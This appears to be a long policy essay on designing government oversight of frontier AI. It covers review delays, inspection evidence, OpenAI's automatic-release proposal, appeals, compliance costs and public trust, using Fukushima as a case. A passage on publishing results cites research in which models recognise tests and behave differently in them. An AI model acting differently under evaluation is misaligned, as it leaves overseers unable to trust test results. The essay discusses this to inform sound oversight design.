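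A captured regulator may help firms by failing to act, which agency records don't usually cover. According to Moss and Carpenter, Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz propose that the White House office that reviews federal regulations should also examine agencies' inaction. A simple version for an AI overseer would require a signed note whenever staff recommended action and a superior declined to take it. If the official let the company release the model with its safeguard unfinished, the note would record what the tests had found, whom she had spoken to at the company and why she thought the month was unnecessary.

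## How much does oversight delay or cost, and what limits that?

An official who has to sign a note whenever she approves a release may find it safer to refuse. If she blocks a harmless model, her mistake is hard to prove, and the people the model would have helped will probably never know. An overseer can therefore resist all pressure from developers and still do harm by making them wait or spend money for no good reason.

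Oversight can obstruct a developer in several ways. The company earns nothing from a finished model while it waits for a decision. Engineers may spend weeks answering questions instead of making models better or safer. An inspector may take a valuable training method to a rival. Different governments may demand the same test in different formats. Some rules cost so much to follow that only large companies can afford them.

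A justified stop also costs money, but preventing dangerous releases is the overseer's job. Suppose the developer with the unfinished safeguard has to wait 30 days for the safeguard to pass its tests, and the overseer then takes another 20 days to read the results because its staff are busy. If waiting costs the developer $200 million a month, the first delay costs $200 million and the second about $133 million, but only the second is waste. It helps to keep a daily record of what everyone was waiting for, because the developer will be tempted to blame the overseer for all 50 days, and the overseer to say that safety required them.

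### Inspections and jobs

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used records from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 Californian workplaces in dangerous industries that safety officials had picked for a random inspection with 409 similar workplaces that had not had one. After the inspections, injuries fell by about 9.5 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent. The study found no detectable change in employment, payroll, sales, credit ratings or the firms' chances of survival, so it doesn't support critics' claim that workplace inspections make firms less competitive and destroy jobs.

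The researchers did not know the full list of workplaces from which officials chose the ones to inspect, so they had to find a comparison group themselves. For this reason, the US Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate in a review with the same title as the study. A study of this size could also miss a small loss of jobs.

The same team later studied a federal inspection lottery that covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The team again found no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival. An inspection cost the government about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries.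 That is cheap even if the true effect is somewhat smaller.

These studies are good evidence that officials can inspect a business without damaging it. But factories usually keep running during an inspection, so the studies are almost no help in estimating the cost of holding back a finished product. Nobody could expect a clear answer from a similar study of AI either, because injuries are common enough to count, while there are only about five frontier developers and very few catastrophes.

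### Closer supervision of banks

Bank supervision is a closer comparison because it continues all year and relies on officials' judgement. Supervisors pay more attention to risky banks, so simply comparing banks that get more supervision with those that get less would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by using the Federal Reserve's twelve regional districts, whose boundaries have not changed since 1913. The largest banks in each district get extra attention, so a medium-sized bank may get it in St Louis while a similar bank in New York ranks too low.

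Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 confirmed this. The top banks in a district received at least twice as many hours of supervision as their size, complexity and riskiness would predict. Hirtle and her colleagues then matched each top bank with two similar banks that were not at the top of their own districts, and compared the groups from 1991 to 2014.

The closely supervised banks had about 25 per cent fewer bad loans, though this difference was only weakly significant, and their earnings varied about 40 per cent less. The gap was widest in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. Profits were similar in both groups, and the closely supervised banks grew no more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues reported the same pattern in the 2020 *Journal of Finance* version of the paper.

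This is encouraging for proposals to place permanent teams of officials at AI developers, but it has limits. All the banks had some supervision, so the study compares more supervision with less. It excluded the very largest banks, which most resemble frontier developers in their importance, because no other banks were similar enough to match with them. Hirtle and colleagues could not rule out hidden differences between the groups or say which of the supervisors' actions helped. They also worked for the New York Fed, one of the supervisors. Other studies they cite found that tougher supervisory standards were associated with slower lending growth.

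Bank supervisors rarely make a bank wait before it can lend. An AI supervisor who followed a developer all year might cause as little disruption, but the bank study did not examine delays like a month-long hold on each release.

### Drug reviews before a deadline

Drug companies must wait for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new drug before they can sell it. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. By 2012 the deadlines were six months for the most urgent drugs and ten months for most others.

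Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before its review deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Such withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 1.3 to about 28.

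FDA officials disputed the findings. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used data on withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts, and again found that approvals clustered just before the deadline and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. They suggest that reviewers ran short of time in the last stage, when they settle a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also criticized this paper in a published comment, *Time Enough for Safety*, so the size of the effect remains in dispute.

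Deadlines may not be the cause of the harm, because a drug with confusing evidence may both take longer to review and be more dangerous. Even if deadlines do cause mistakes, they also benefit patients who get a good drug months earlier. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the gain in speed could outweigh the harm.

This explanation of why an agency might rush also applies well to AI. A missed deadline is immediately visible and may hurt the agency's budget, while the damage from approving something dangerous may appear years later or not at all. An AI overseer would face the same choice with less time, because proposed AI reviews would take weeks, while the FDA has months. A developer can withdraw or change a model faster than a drug company can remove a drug from pharmacies, but it can't recall copies that customers have already downloaded or undo what the model has already done.

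### OpenAI's proposal for automatic release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law that would limit how long oversight can delay a model's release. Once CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, had enough experts and equipment, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. The law would set a time limit for the evaluation, which OpenAI doesn't specify. If CAISI was too busy or lacked the hardware to finish in time, the developer could release the model "without penalty". By contrast, a drug still has to wait if the FDA misses a deadline.

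CAISI could not block a release even if it finished its evaluation on time. It would recommend precautions, and the developer would decide what to do, then publish the findings and its response. OpenAI wants to protect iterative deployment, which means releasing models in small steps and learning from how people use them. It also wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

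There is a decent argument for automatic release. Without it, an agency can block a product by not deciding, perhaps because a minister has cut its staff or because delay is easier to defend than refusal, and the developer has no decision to challenge. A firm date also lets the developer plan a launch.

Khan (2026) annotated OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* provision by provision, in a reprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She objects that the rule would have least force when CAISI was most overloaded. She calls an evaluator that can't withhold permission "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system to find its faults.) She accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers. But publicity and lawsuits can't undo a catastrophe,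 and she would rather give CAISI a limited extension when it runs out of time.

Under OpenAI's plan, though, the developer could release the model whatever CAISI found, so a missed deadline would mainly deprive the public of the findings. Congress could fix this by requiring CAISI to finish the evaluation after the release and publish it. Automatic release would matter much more under a law that let officials stop a model, because officials who missed the deadline for lack of staff could not stop the release. Anthropic proposed such a law eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. According to Khan, it would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests.

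Automatic release would also affect how reviewers and developers behave. An FDA reviewer who is short of time still has to sign a decision, but a CAISI reviewer could let the time run out without anyone having approved the model. A developer might answer questions slowly to use up the review time, though CAISI could easily prevent this by stopping the clock while it waits for an answer. A developer might also submit its riskiest model in the busiest week of the year, and it would be hard to prove that the timing was deliberate.

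### Two review teams for 42 releases

The number of reviews an overseer can finish depends on its staffing, as a calculation with invented figures shows. If developers release 42 models a year that need a review, and each review takes one team 30 days, the reviews require 1,260 days of work. A team working every day of the year could do 365, so the overseer would need about 3.5 teams, and in practice at least four. With only two, it could finish at most 24 reviews a year. The rule determines what happens to the other 18 models.

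| Rule | Models reviewed in the first year | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Every model waits for a full review | 24 | 18 are unfinished at the end of the year, and a new model would wait nearly nine months for its review to start |
| Automatic release after 30 days | At most 24 | At least 18 go out without a finished review |
| Shorter reviews for everyone | 42 | Each model gets about 17 days instead of 30 |

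The last rule might look best in an annual report, because the overseer would have reviewed every model on time. But it also most resembles the rushed drug approvals.

Khan's extension would help when several developers happened to release models in the same month, but it would only briefly relieve a permanent shortage. If the two teams had an extra 30 days for each model and releases arrived evenly, they would run out of time again after about six weeks.

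More staff would solve the problem and would cost much less than the delay. Four teams of ten people, at $500,000 a person, would cost $20 million a year, a tenth of what one developer might lose in a month. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI five times as much. Khan thinks the money would go mainly to experts, whom developers can pay far more, and to secure computing facilities for classified work. The tests themselves take comparatively little computing power.

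Reviewing fewer models would also work. If half of the 42 releases were minor updates that needed only a quick check, the remaining 21 would keep 1.7 teams busy, and two teams would nearly always be enough. The company shouldn't decide alone which updates are minor, as the 737 MAX showed.

### What compliance costs a developer

Developers know best what oversight costs them, but they have an interest in reporting a high figure. Governments also estimate costs before they pass laws. In 2021, consultants for the European Commission estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality controls that the AI Act requires for high-risk uses such as hiring software. That forecast covered products built for particular purposes rather than frontier models.

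Frontier AI laws are too new to show much about long-run costs, and even California's has been in force for less than a year. Neither American nor European law yet makes a developer wait for a government review before every release, so nobody can have measured the cost of that wait in either place. Developers' spending on voluntary assessments is a poor guide to that cost, because developers choose the scope and can stop when they like.

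An invented example suggests that most of the cost would come from delay. If our developer assigned 30 engineers to a review for a month and each cost it $1 million a year, their time would cost $2.5 million. An assessor might add $3 million. A month's delay would cost about 36 times as much as the two combined. A large developer should therefore be willing to pay for more reviewers if that shortens the queue, as the drug companies were in 1992.

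For a small company it may be the other way round. Suppose staff, secure facilities and an outside assessor cost $5 million a year whatever the company's size. That is 0.025 per cent of our developer's $20 billion turnover, but 10 per cent of the turnover of a $50 million start-up.

Better figures would be easy to collect. An overseer could publish how long each review took, how many days it spent waiting for the developer, and how often it requested information another agency already had. Developers could report staff hours in a standard format, and auditors could check a sample. Regulators would then know whether to hire more reviewers or request less information.

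### Size thresholds

The usual way to protect small companies is to exempt them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would exempt them from its strictest duties. OpenAI says it wants a law that doesn't burden start-ups or lock in today's industry structure. Khan replies that audits and pre-release evaluations would still make it harder for a start-up on the verge of becoming a frontier developer. We can't tell whether a law protects such start-ups or the established companies without knowing where the exemption ends and who pays for the audits and evaluations.

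A high threshold also creates safety risks, because a small company below it may train a dangerous model if computing gets cheaper or it copies a larger rival's methods. A company just below the threshold also has a reason to stay there or to split itself in two.

Basing review fees on a developer's income would remove much of the barrier they create for small companies. The start-up in the example might pay $50,000 towards its first review, and a fund supported by the largest developers would pay the rest. The duty to have a review could then depend on what the model can do. The start-up would still have to prepare for the review, and a month's wait could put a company that is running out of money out of business. Reviewers should probably take such companies first when the queue is long.

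### Continuous review

A reviewer who first sees a model 30 days before its release has to learn how it works, find the relevant records and run the tests in that time. A permanent team would already know the company and could test early versions during training, so it might need only ten days before the release.

In the example with 42 releases, that would save developers time by cutting the work done while a model waits from 1,260 days to 420. The total work would probably increase, though, because the team would also study models the company never released. Five permanent teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would be much more expensive than four review teams of ten.

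Continuous review can become a burden if supervisors ask for a new report every week and never cancel an old one. They have some reason to limit their requests, since they need the company's continued cooperation. A yearly review could cancel any regular report that nobody had used.

### Recognising each other's tests

A developer that sells worldwide may have to satisfy California, New York, the EU and perhaps a federal agency. Khan points out that the existing laws and codes don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. OpenAI wants common standards so that one audit can serve several jurisdictions, and federal law to replace state laws on the same risks.

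Governments can reduce duplicate testing and still make their own decisions. If three overseers each took 20 days to test a model, one after another, the developer would wait 60 days. If they agreed on one 20-day set of tests and then each spent five days studying the results at the same time, the developer would wait 25 days. The EU could still withdraw a model that the United States accepted.

Accepting another government's verdict saves even more time but is riskier. Aviation regulators had long relied heavily on the FAA's judgement of American planes. After the second 737 MAX crash, China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did, and the European regulator later insisted on its own review before letting the plane fly again. With AI, a mistake in one country's tests could let a dangerous model into every market that relies on them. Khan also warns that a single set of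 standards would give industry only one to influence.

Sharing test results while letting each overseer add a few tests of its own seems a reasonable compromise. The extra tests would also show whether one country's testers kept missing problems.

### Secure viewing rooms

A secure viewing room makes it harder for an inspector to leak a developer's secrets. Inspectors read records on computers that the company controls, and they can't copy or remove them. They can take their own notes with them after someone has checked the notes for secrets.

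Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened something similar in Britain in 2010. Staff with security clearance examined its source code, under a board led by a British intelligence official. In 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment, partly because the staff could not confirm that the equipment ran the code they had examined. An AI inspector would need proof that the logs in the room were complete and that the model there was the one customers would get. The AI company could give the overseer a digital fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters that changes if the file is altered.

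Working in the company's room also slows inspectors, who may have to travel there and can't use their own software on thousands of logs unless the company installs it. The company may also be able to see which files they open and guess what they suspect. For the most sensitive tests, the overseer would do better with its own secure facility. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI access to classified computers, though Khan notes that buying and securing them is a large project.

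### A fast appeal

A developer that thinks a delay is unreasonable needs someone to complain to before it ends. American courts are rarely fast enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, people can also sue to make an agency act only if the law requires the action. A binding deadline would therefore give a developer a stronger case than a general instruction to be quick.

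A standing panel with technical staff could decide within five working days. It would ask whether the open question was serious, whether more time would help answer it, and whether the overseer was using that time. In the case of the unfinished safeguard, it would probably uphold the 30 days and reject the 20 that followed. The overseer could also be required to get the panel's agreement to any second extension, so that a short delay did not become permanent.

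Developers would appeal often, since a successful appeal could be worth $200 million and a failed one might cost a few hundred thousand dollars in lawyers' fees. Charging the loser would discourage only the weakest appeals. The panel should also hear the overseer's own technical staff if they think their superiors are about to approve a model too early, because otherwise all the pressure on the panel would be for speed.

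### Competitors and foreign rivals

Developers' most serious objection is that their rivals may not have to wait. If an American company holds back its model for a month and a Chinese company does not, customers may switch and not come back. Governments may lose a tool that could help them defend their computer networks. A country whose companies fall behind will also have less influence over how others build AI. OpenAI opens its blueprint by claiming that the countries that use AI successfully will shape the century. It expects competition to get fiercer as AI speeds up the development of new AI.

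This argument is strongest when the lead is short, the rival is free to release and the overseer delays models that would have done no harm. It is weaker when rivals face the same rule. A law can require every company, American or foreign, that sells a frontier model in the United States to submit it for review. That protects American companies from unequal treatment at home, but not in India or Brazil. Chinese companies also face rules at home. Since 2023 many have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, though much of the assessment concerns political content, and the rules don't cover models that companies use only internally.

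Delays from successive reviews add up less than people tend to think. If reviews hold back three models in a row by a month each, the third is one month late, not three, as long as engineers can work on the next model while they wait. Some of the loss may still build up, because a late release also delays what the developer learns from customers and the revenue it uses to train the next model. A company with a six-month lead could tolerate a one-month delay, but one with a three-week lead could no longer release first.

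A country can also lose its lead by releasing models early. If thieves copied a model because its developer had skimped on security, a foreign rival would get for free what had cost billions of dollars to train. A serious accident could lead to rules much harsher than a month's review. Each government can also use its rival's haste to excuse its own. An agreement between them would deal with that better than one side's promise to wait, but it would take much longer to arrange.

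A foreign rival may sometimes be so close that a month's delay matters more than the open safety question. The engineers at CAISI would be badly placed to judge this, because it depends on intelligence and foreign policy. The law could let a senior minister shorten a review for that reason. The minister would have to sign the order, tell legislators what the reviewers had not yet checked, and let the reviewers finish after the release.

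## What wins or loses the public's trust in an overseer?

When a minister shortens a safety review because a foreign rival is close, the intelligence behind her decision is usually secret, so the public has to take her word for it. People also have to take the rest of an AI overseer's work largely on trust, because few of them could interpret a safety test and some test results are too dangerous to publish.

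An overseer needs the public's trust. If it holds back a popular model for a month, customers will complain to legislators, who are more likely to defend the overseer if voters trust it. A hospital may also leave a safe and useful system switched off if nobody believes the overseer's judgment that it is safe.

### Deserving trust and having it

An overseer deserves trust if it is competent, honest and reliable, but whether people trust it is a separate matter. Investors wrongly trusted the credit rating agencies until 2008, and the public could distrust a careful AI institute because half its staff once worked for developers. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. An advertising campaign could increase trust in a bad overseer as easily as in a good one.

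Someone who can't read a safety test can still use indirect signs to judge the experts who can. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses two philosophers' views on this. John Hardwig argued that relying on experts is rational because they work among peers who check and contradict them. Alvin Goldman suggested looking at how an expert fares in argument with rivals, whether other experts agree with her, how often she has been right before and whether she has a conflict of interest.

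Rost thinks these signs fail for a frontier AI system, which has no community of equals to contradict it. But an overseer's staff are human experts, and the overseer could make the signs easier to see. It could publish dissents by its staff, invite outside assessors to attack its conclusions, and report how often models it approved later caused trouble. Agreement among people who assess AI should count for less than usual, though, because many of them share friends and ideas about the risks.

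### What gives an overseer the right to decide?

Political theorists ask when a body has the right to make decisions for other people, which is a different question from whether those people like it. Rost takes six requirements from their work:

- **Legitimacy:** the body justifies its decisions with reasons that the people bound by them can understand and reasonably accept.
- **Accountability:** those who develop or run the AI system answer to an independent forum, in Bovens's sense.
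- **Corrigibility:** somebody outside can correct, restrict or shut down the AI system.
- **Non-domination:** people can challenge and overturn decisions that affect them, so nobody has arbitrary power over their lives.
- **Subsidiarity:** authority sits at the lowest level that can use it effectively.
- **Institutional resilience:** the arrangement keeps working when part of it fails.

An overseer that held back a model for a month without giving reasons would do badly on legitimacy, even if the delay was wise. If nobody could appeal the decision, the overseer would also do badly on non-domination.

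Rost applied the requirements to six arrangements, asking the same question about each and rating the answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. One of the six, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspects nuclear sites and serves as a comparison.

| Arrangement | Strong on | Adequate on | Strained on | Failing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | – | Corrigibility, subsidiarity, resilience | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination | – |
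| FDA rules for medical AI | Accountability, corrigibility | Legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity | Resilience | – |
| EU AI Act | – | Corrigibility, subsidiarity, resilience | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination | – |
| IAEA inspections | Accountability, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, resilience | Corrigibility, non-domination | – |
| UK AISI | – | Accountability, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, non-domination, resilience | Corrigibility |
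| Developers' voluntary commitments | – | – | Corrigibility, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination, resilience |

The FDA does best because it can recall a device and because any qualified person can review the evidence behind an approval. UK AISI fails on corrigibility because it can't make a developer change or withhold a model. Its legitimacy is strained partly because ministers created it without a law and left bias and discrimination out of its work. The voluntary commitments fail on four requirements because developers write the standards, test themselves against them and interpret the results.

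These ratings are Rost's judgement alone, and some are debatable. The voluntary commitments score higher on corrigibility than UK AISI because developers can correct their own models, but his question was about correction by outsiders. He admits that another analyst could rate them as failing. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Rost describes self-reporting as the only check on these commitments, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to embedded assessors.

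Rost suspects that legitimacy and non-domination get harder to achieve as AI systems outgrow their overseers' understanding. He acknowledges that his sample can't establish this, because the most capable systems also have the weakest institutions. Without the voluntary commitments and the IAEA, the number of strained or failing ratings goes from three to one to three to four as the systems become more capable, which is barely a trend. The FDA's results suggest that a legislature can do a lot with ordinary legal powers before it runs into the deeper problem Rost suspects.

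### Whom do people want in charge?

Americans have little faith in the people who run technology companies. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33 per cent had confidence in them in November, a smaller share than for the other groups Pew asked about. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from late September, found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

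People don't have much more confidence in the government. Two thirds of the 2,064 adults in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use. Yet 65 per cent of the 1,330 adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey (2026) said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many people therefore want more regulation from a government they don't expect to do it well, which may be why independent experts appeal to them.

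Some of the polls on who should oversee AI come from groups with a stake in the answer. Fathom (2025) interviewed 2,036 people, and Fathom's *AI Governance* repeated the questions in 2026. Fathom takes no money from companies, but it campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs). It announced the 2026 results in *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* while state legislators were considering bills on that model. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates safety rules, made voters choose between pairs of options for *The AI Safety Majority*. Gallup and the polling firm Verasight, whose *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults, have less at stake.

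| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fathom, 2025 | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Independent experts 56%, tech companies 50%, federal government 35% |
| Fathom, 2026 | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Independent experts 71%, tech companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Who should make the rules? | Government 54%, companies jointly 53%, each company for itself 16% |
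| AI Policy Institute | Should government or companies lead on standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in a safety dispute? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI down? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

Independent experts get strong support in polls that mention them. In Gallup's survey, 72 per cent wanted such experts to test AI systems before release. But "independent" and "expert" are flattering words. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would be private firms that developers choose and hire, and support might be much lower if pollsters described them that way.

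Differences in wording probably also explain why 61 per cent of respondents trust tech companies to govern AI in one poll, while only 24 per cent have some or a lot of trust in AI companies' leaders in another. Someone may think a company understands its technology and still dislike its chief executive. Even so, the 37-point gap is a good reason not to base a law on any single poll result.

When Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic.

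Outside the United States, people seem to judge a regulator partly by what they think of its country. *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a survey of 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries. A median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, against 35 per cent for the US and 34 per cent for the EU. In Peru, 57 per cent of those who viewed China favourably trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 per cent of those who didn't. Few Peruvians have probably studied Chinese AI law, so the details of an overseer's design may affect its reputation abroad less than its designers hope. In a different group of 25 countries in 2025, people tended to trust the EU most.

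### What support in a poll leaves out

Poll respondents can support several goals without choosing between them. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81 per cent of the 1,202 adults in Quinnipiac's September poll put safety before innovation, while 69 per cent said it was important to stay ahead of China. The poll doesn't show what they would want if a month's delay put that lead at risk.

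Fathom tried to deal with this by including drawbacks in its principles, such as verification "even if it slows innovation", and by making people choose between the principles. That is better than asking whether they like safety. But respondents gave up nothing by answering, and hardly any had ever waited for a product because an AI overseer was checking it.

Supporting the creation of an overseer is also different from trusting one that exists. Researchers could get closer to measuring that trust by giving different people different descriptions of the same body. The descriptions would vary in whether developers or a public fund paid for it, and in whether ordinary citizens had seats on its board. Everyone would then read that the body had approved a model that later broke into a hospital's computers. Comparing the groups would show which features protected trust after a failure, at least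 among people who had read about the body for only ten minutes.

### Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

Japan had to rebuild its nuclear overseer after a failure. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

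The regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. NISA had protected the industry's reputation more carefully than the safety of its plants. In 2000 a former inspector told officials that TEPCO had concealed damage at the plant. The officials told TEPCO who he was, told it to inspect its own reactors and let the reactors keep running. The public learned about the falsified records only in 2002. NISA also asked at least one power company to get residents to ask favourable questions at a public meeting in 2007. That request became public in 2011.

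Many people had believed the assurances. In a government survey in 2009, about 60 per cent wanted Japan to promote nuclear power further.

After the accident, Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The commission used its power to demand documents when NISA ignored its requests. It interviewed more than 1,100 people and held almost all its meetings in public. In July 2012 it called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power to the plant. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but did not order it to. In the early 1990s, officials had asked power companies to help write the explanation of why the companies need not plan for a long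 blackout.

The commission wanted a regulator independent of the power companies, politics and the parts of government that promoted nuclear energy. The Diet had already passed a law to replace NISA, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened that September. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the consent of both houses of the Diet. The NRA is attached to the environment ministry, and its officials are generally not allowed to return to ministries that promote nuclear power. It streams its meetings online. Old reactors must meet its new standards before restarting, whereas NISA had little power to impose new standards on existing plants.

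The NRA has been much tougher. In 2021 it stopped TEPCO from starting its huge Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, including an employee using a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. The ban lasted more than two years. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. By the end of 2025, only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had been cleared and restarted.

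Public trust has recovered more slowly than the regulator improved. In 2016 a court barred two NRA-approved reactors from running, though a higher court reversed this a year later. The NRA approved two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2017, but the local governor did not agree to a restart until November 2025. The ban explains only part of that wait. In a February 2023 newspaper poll, 51 per cent of respondents supported restarting reactors and 42 per cent opposed it, the first majority in favour since the accident. But electricity had become very expensive after Russia invaded Ukraine, so some supporters may have been motivated more by cheaper power than by trust in the NRA.

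That same month the NRA accepted a government plan to let some reactors run for more than 60 years. One of its five commissioners voted against it, saying the change did not make anyone safer. His public dissent probably made the NRA look less united, but it let people see that somebody inside was still prepared to object.

Japan's experience suggests that a legislature can redesign an overseer in about a year, but that the public may take more than a decade to trust it. Legislators working on AI would do better to separate the job of promoting AI from the job of overseeing it before an accident happens. The administration has instead told the Super Intelligence Force, its AI task force, both to advise on oversight and to keep America ahead.

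### The risk of publishing failures

NISA kept problems quiet to protect confidence in nuclear power, and officials overseeing AI may be tempted to do the same. If an overseer reports that a model got past its safeguard, people will think less of the developer. They may think better of the overseer for catching the fault, or ask why it didn't catch it sooner. If the overseer says nothing, both keep their reputations until somebody leaks the story and the public learns about both the fault and the cover-up.

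Suppose an overseer's officials hide ten failures a year, and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaking. The chance that at least one from the first year leaks is 65 per cent, and after three years it is 96 per cent. Secrecy is therefore a bad bet for the overseer. But a director who plans to leave after a year has a 35 per cent chance that none of the failures hidden in that year will leak, and her successor may have to deal with any later leak.

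Openness does not reliably raise trust either. In experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea, published in 2013 by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, greater transparency had little effect on people's trust in government and sometimes lowered it. Experiments like these measure first reactions, so they can't show what happens when people discover years later that officials hid something. In Verasight's poll, 89 per cent wanted companies to publish safety tests of their most powerful systems, but people who want to see the results can still lose trust when the results are bad.

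An overseer can make a failed test less shocking by publishing results routinely. If readers know that 12 of last year's 42 models failed their first test, they are less likely to treat another failure as a scandal. Kalkar and colleagues propose that every IVO evaluation end with a public statement in a standard format, which would also help readers compare results.

Publishing a result helps only if it is right. Rost distinguishes between a company's trade secrets, which a law can force it to disclose, and models that recognise a test and behave differently in it. He cites research in which models recognised tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy. An honest overseer could therefore publish all its results and still mislead people about how a model would behave in use. Nguyen and colleagues want an oversight body to say plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.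 That would make its first reports less reassuring, but the overseer would have less to take back if a model it had passed caused harm.

The overseer should also publish its own mistakes. Security may justify delaying publication while a developer repairs a fault, and redacting details after that, but it does not justify hiding an approval that the overseer now regrets.

### Catastrophes, jobs and privacy

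The FRONTIER Act and Illinois's audit law focus on catastrophes, and Nguyen and colleagues think the public won't trust a body that ignores everything else. Kalkar and colleagues also want a broader remit, with IVOs examining how AI affects work and services, whether disabled people can use it, and who benefits from it. Their evaluators would study systems in the offices and public services that use them, because testing the underlying model can't show how an employer uses it to sort job applicants.

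Polls show that people have a wide range of worries about AI. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that about eight in ten people thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many thought the same about protecting workers. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that most people expected AI to put their personal information at risk. In September, 52 per cent of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents.

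People might still accept an overseer with a narrower job. In Verasight's poll, 80 per cent supported letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. People can trust an aviation regulator to keep planes safe without expecting it to lower fares. An AI overseer is in a weaker position than that regulator only if no other agency deals with jobs or discrimination, because people will then see it as the government's entire response to AI.

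A wide remit would leave an overseer with fewer experts for each problem. If it divided 40 specialists equally between catastrophes, jobs, privacy and discrimination, only ten would examine the dangers that might justify stopping a release. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks will neglect the ones that are hard to measure if their rewards depend on the others. Complaints about unfair hiring software might arrive every week, while a prevented catastrophe would leave nothing to count, so managers under pressure to show results could easily move staff to the complaints.

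A wider remit also brings more opponents. A legislator who disliked the overseer's work on discrimination might cut the budget that paid for its tests for biological weapons risks. An overseer that promised to protect jobs would probably disappoint people, because employers would still replace workers with models it had found safe.

A specialist overseer that has to help other agencies is probably the better arrangement. Existing regulators already enforce laws on privacy, employment and discrimination, but they rarely see what happens inside a developer. Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to share information with the IVOs that evaluate their systems in use. The law could also require the AI overseer to pass relevant evidence to other agencies and publish a list of its referrals and what those agencies did about them.

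If an overseer's staff found customers' medical records in the logs while checking an unfinished safeguard, they could send that evidence to a privacy regulator and keep testing the safeguard. The regulator would deal with the patients' complaint, and the overseer would not have to claim expertise it lacks in medical privacy.
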